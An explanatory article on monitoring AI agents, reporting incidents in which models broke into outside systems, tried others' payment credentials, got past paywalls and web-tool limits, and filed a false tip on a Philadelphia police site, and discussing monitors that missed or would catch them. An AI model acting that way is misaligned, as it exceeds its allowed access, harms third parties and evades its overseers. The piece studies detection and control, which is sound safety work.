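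Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to take the results as evidence of a real system than the model had been during the run. Spectators and a participant with the same weights judged the same evidence, which is unusual, and the spectators did better. The missing context may explain the difference better than the spectator role does, because the participant read each result after long work on the task. The copies also judged only whether the system was real and did not predict the agent's next move.

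A spectator who reads everything can lose this advantage. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated, but they caught the other main incidents. Classifiers that check for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents reported in July, and classifiers that block dangerous actions in coding products would have blocked two. Anthropic ran these tests on incidents it already knew about, so they show what the monitors can catch but not how many false alarms they would raise.

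Rerunning an agent from points in a logged run can show whether it usually behaves as it did in the log, which a single log can't. In one run, an internal research model broke into other organisations' systems, then realised that they were real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same run, it continued the attack most of the time. The stop may therefore have been luck, though someone who read only the original log might expect the model to stop in similar situations.

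### A false tip to the police

A less serious case shows how long an unwanted action can go unnoticed. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on the site, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

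The police learned of this from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the form. The police then found the tip in the site's records, where it was marked as spam and had not been forwarded to them.

A surprisal alarm would probably not have gone off. The model's job was to do typical things on web pages, and filling in a form is typical on a page that has one. Filling in this one was harmful because of whose form it was, which a monitor would have to know or infer. The site correctly labeled the tip as spam, but the label didn't show that the tip came from an AI company's test.

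Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after it notified the police. The report groups the cases into four kinds, in which models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a fee or an access token, or got around the limits of their web tool. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

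Most of the cases are forms of what the company calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Working around obstacles also makes an agent useful. A coding agent that finds another way to install a missing library may look as predictable as one that finds another way past a paywall, and a monitor can tell them apart only with information about which obstacles are intentional.

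Anthropic found the cases in a review that began in July, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian). It has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents, and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. A separate Anthropic risk report also lists automatic checks on its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and on proposed code changes.

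In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, according to Fortune. Сизов describes incidents in which OpenAI's agents worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government, in search of information.

### How early a monitor can warn

A search of old logs finds harm after it has happened. TrajAD is designed to check a run at regular intervals and return the agent to the step before the fault. This helps if the agent can undo what it did, but it can't take back a published package or a tip to the police. Liu and colleagues tested the detector on complete runs, which included everything that followed the fault, so their scores don't show how well it would detect faults partway through a run.

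Other monitors act before the harm occurs. Feng and colleagues' guard model warns when the agent tries to stop, while the missing step can still be added. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a live monitor that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That warning comes one action ahead, whereas Wang and colleagues trained a model to anticipate pitfalls further ahead, up to the agent's next subgoal.

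A long run may show signs of abnormal behavior much earlier. Before Claude Mythos 5 published its package, it had tried to use other people's payment credentials, looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and registered an account with a disposable email address. A monitor could have intervened at any of these steps, before any outside system installed the package.

However, earlier signs are usually weaker evidence. Internet access came before everything else in these incidents, but millions of harmless transcripts also showed signs of it. An attempt to use someone else's payment details is much stronger evidence, but it leaves less time to respond. A developer can act on signs of internet access where it should never occur, such as in a test environment meant to be closed. If an agent needs the internet to do its job, the monitor has to wait for more specific evidence.
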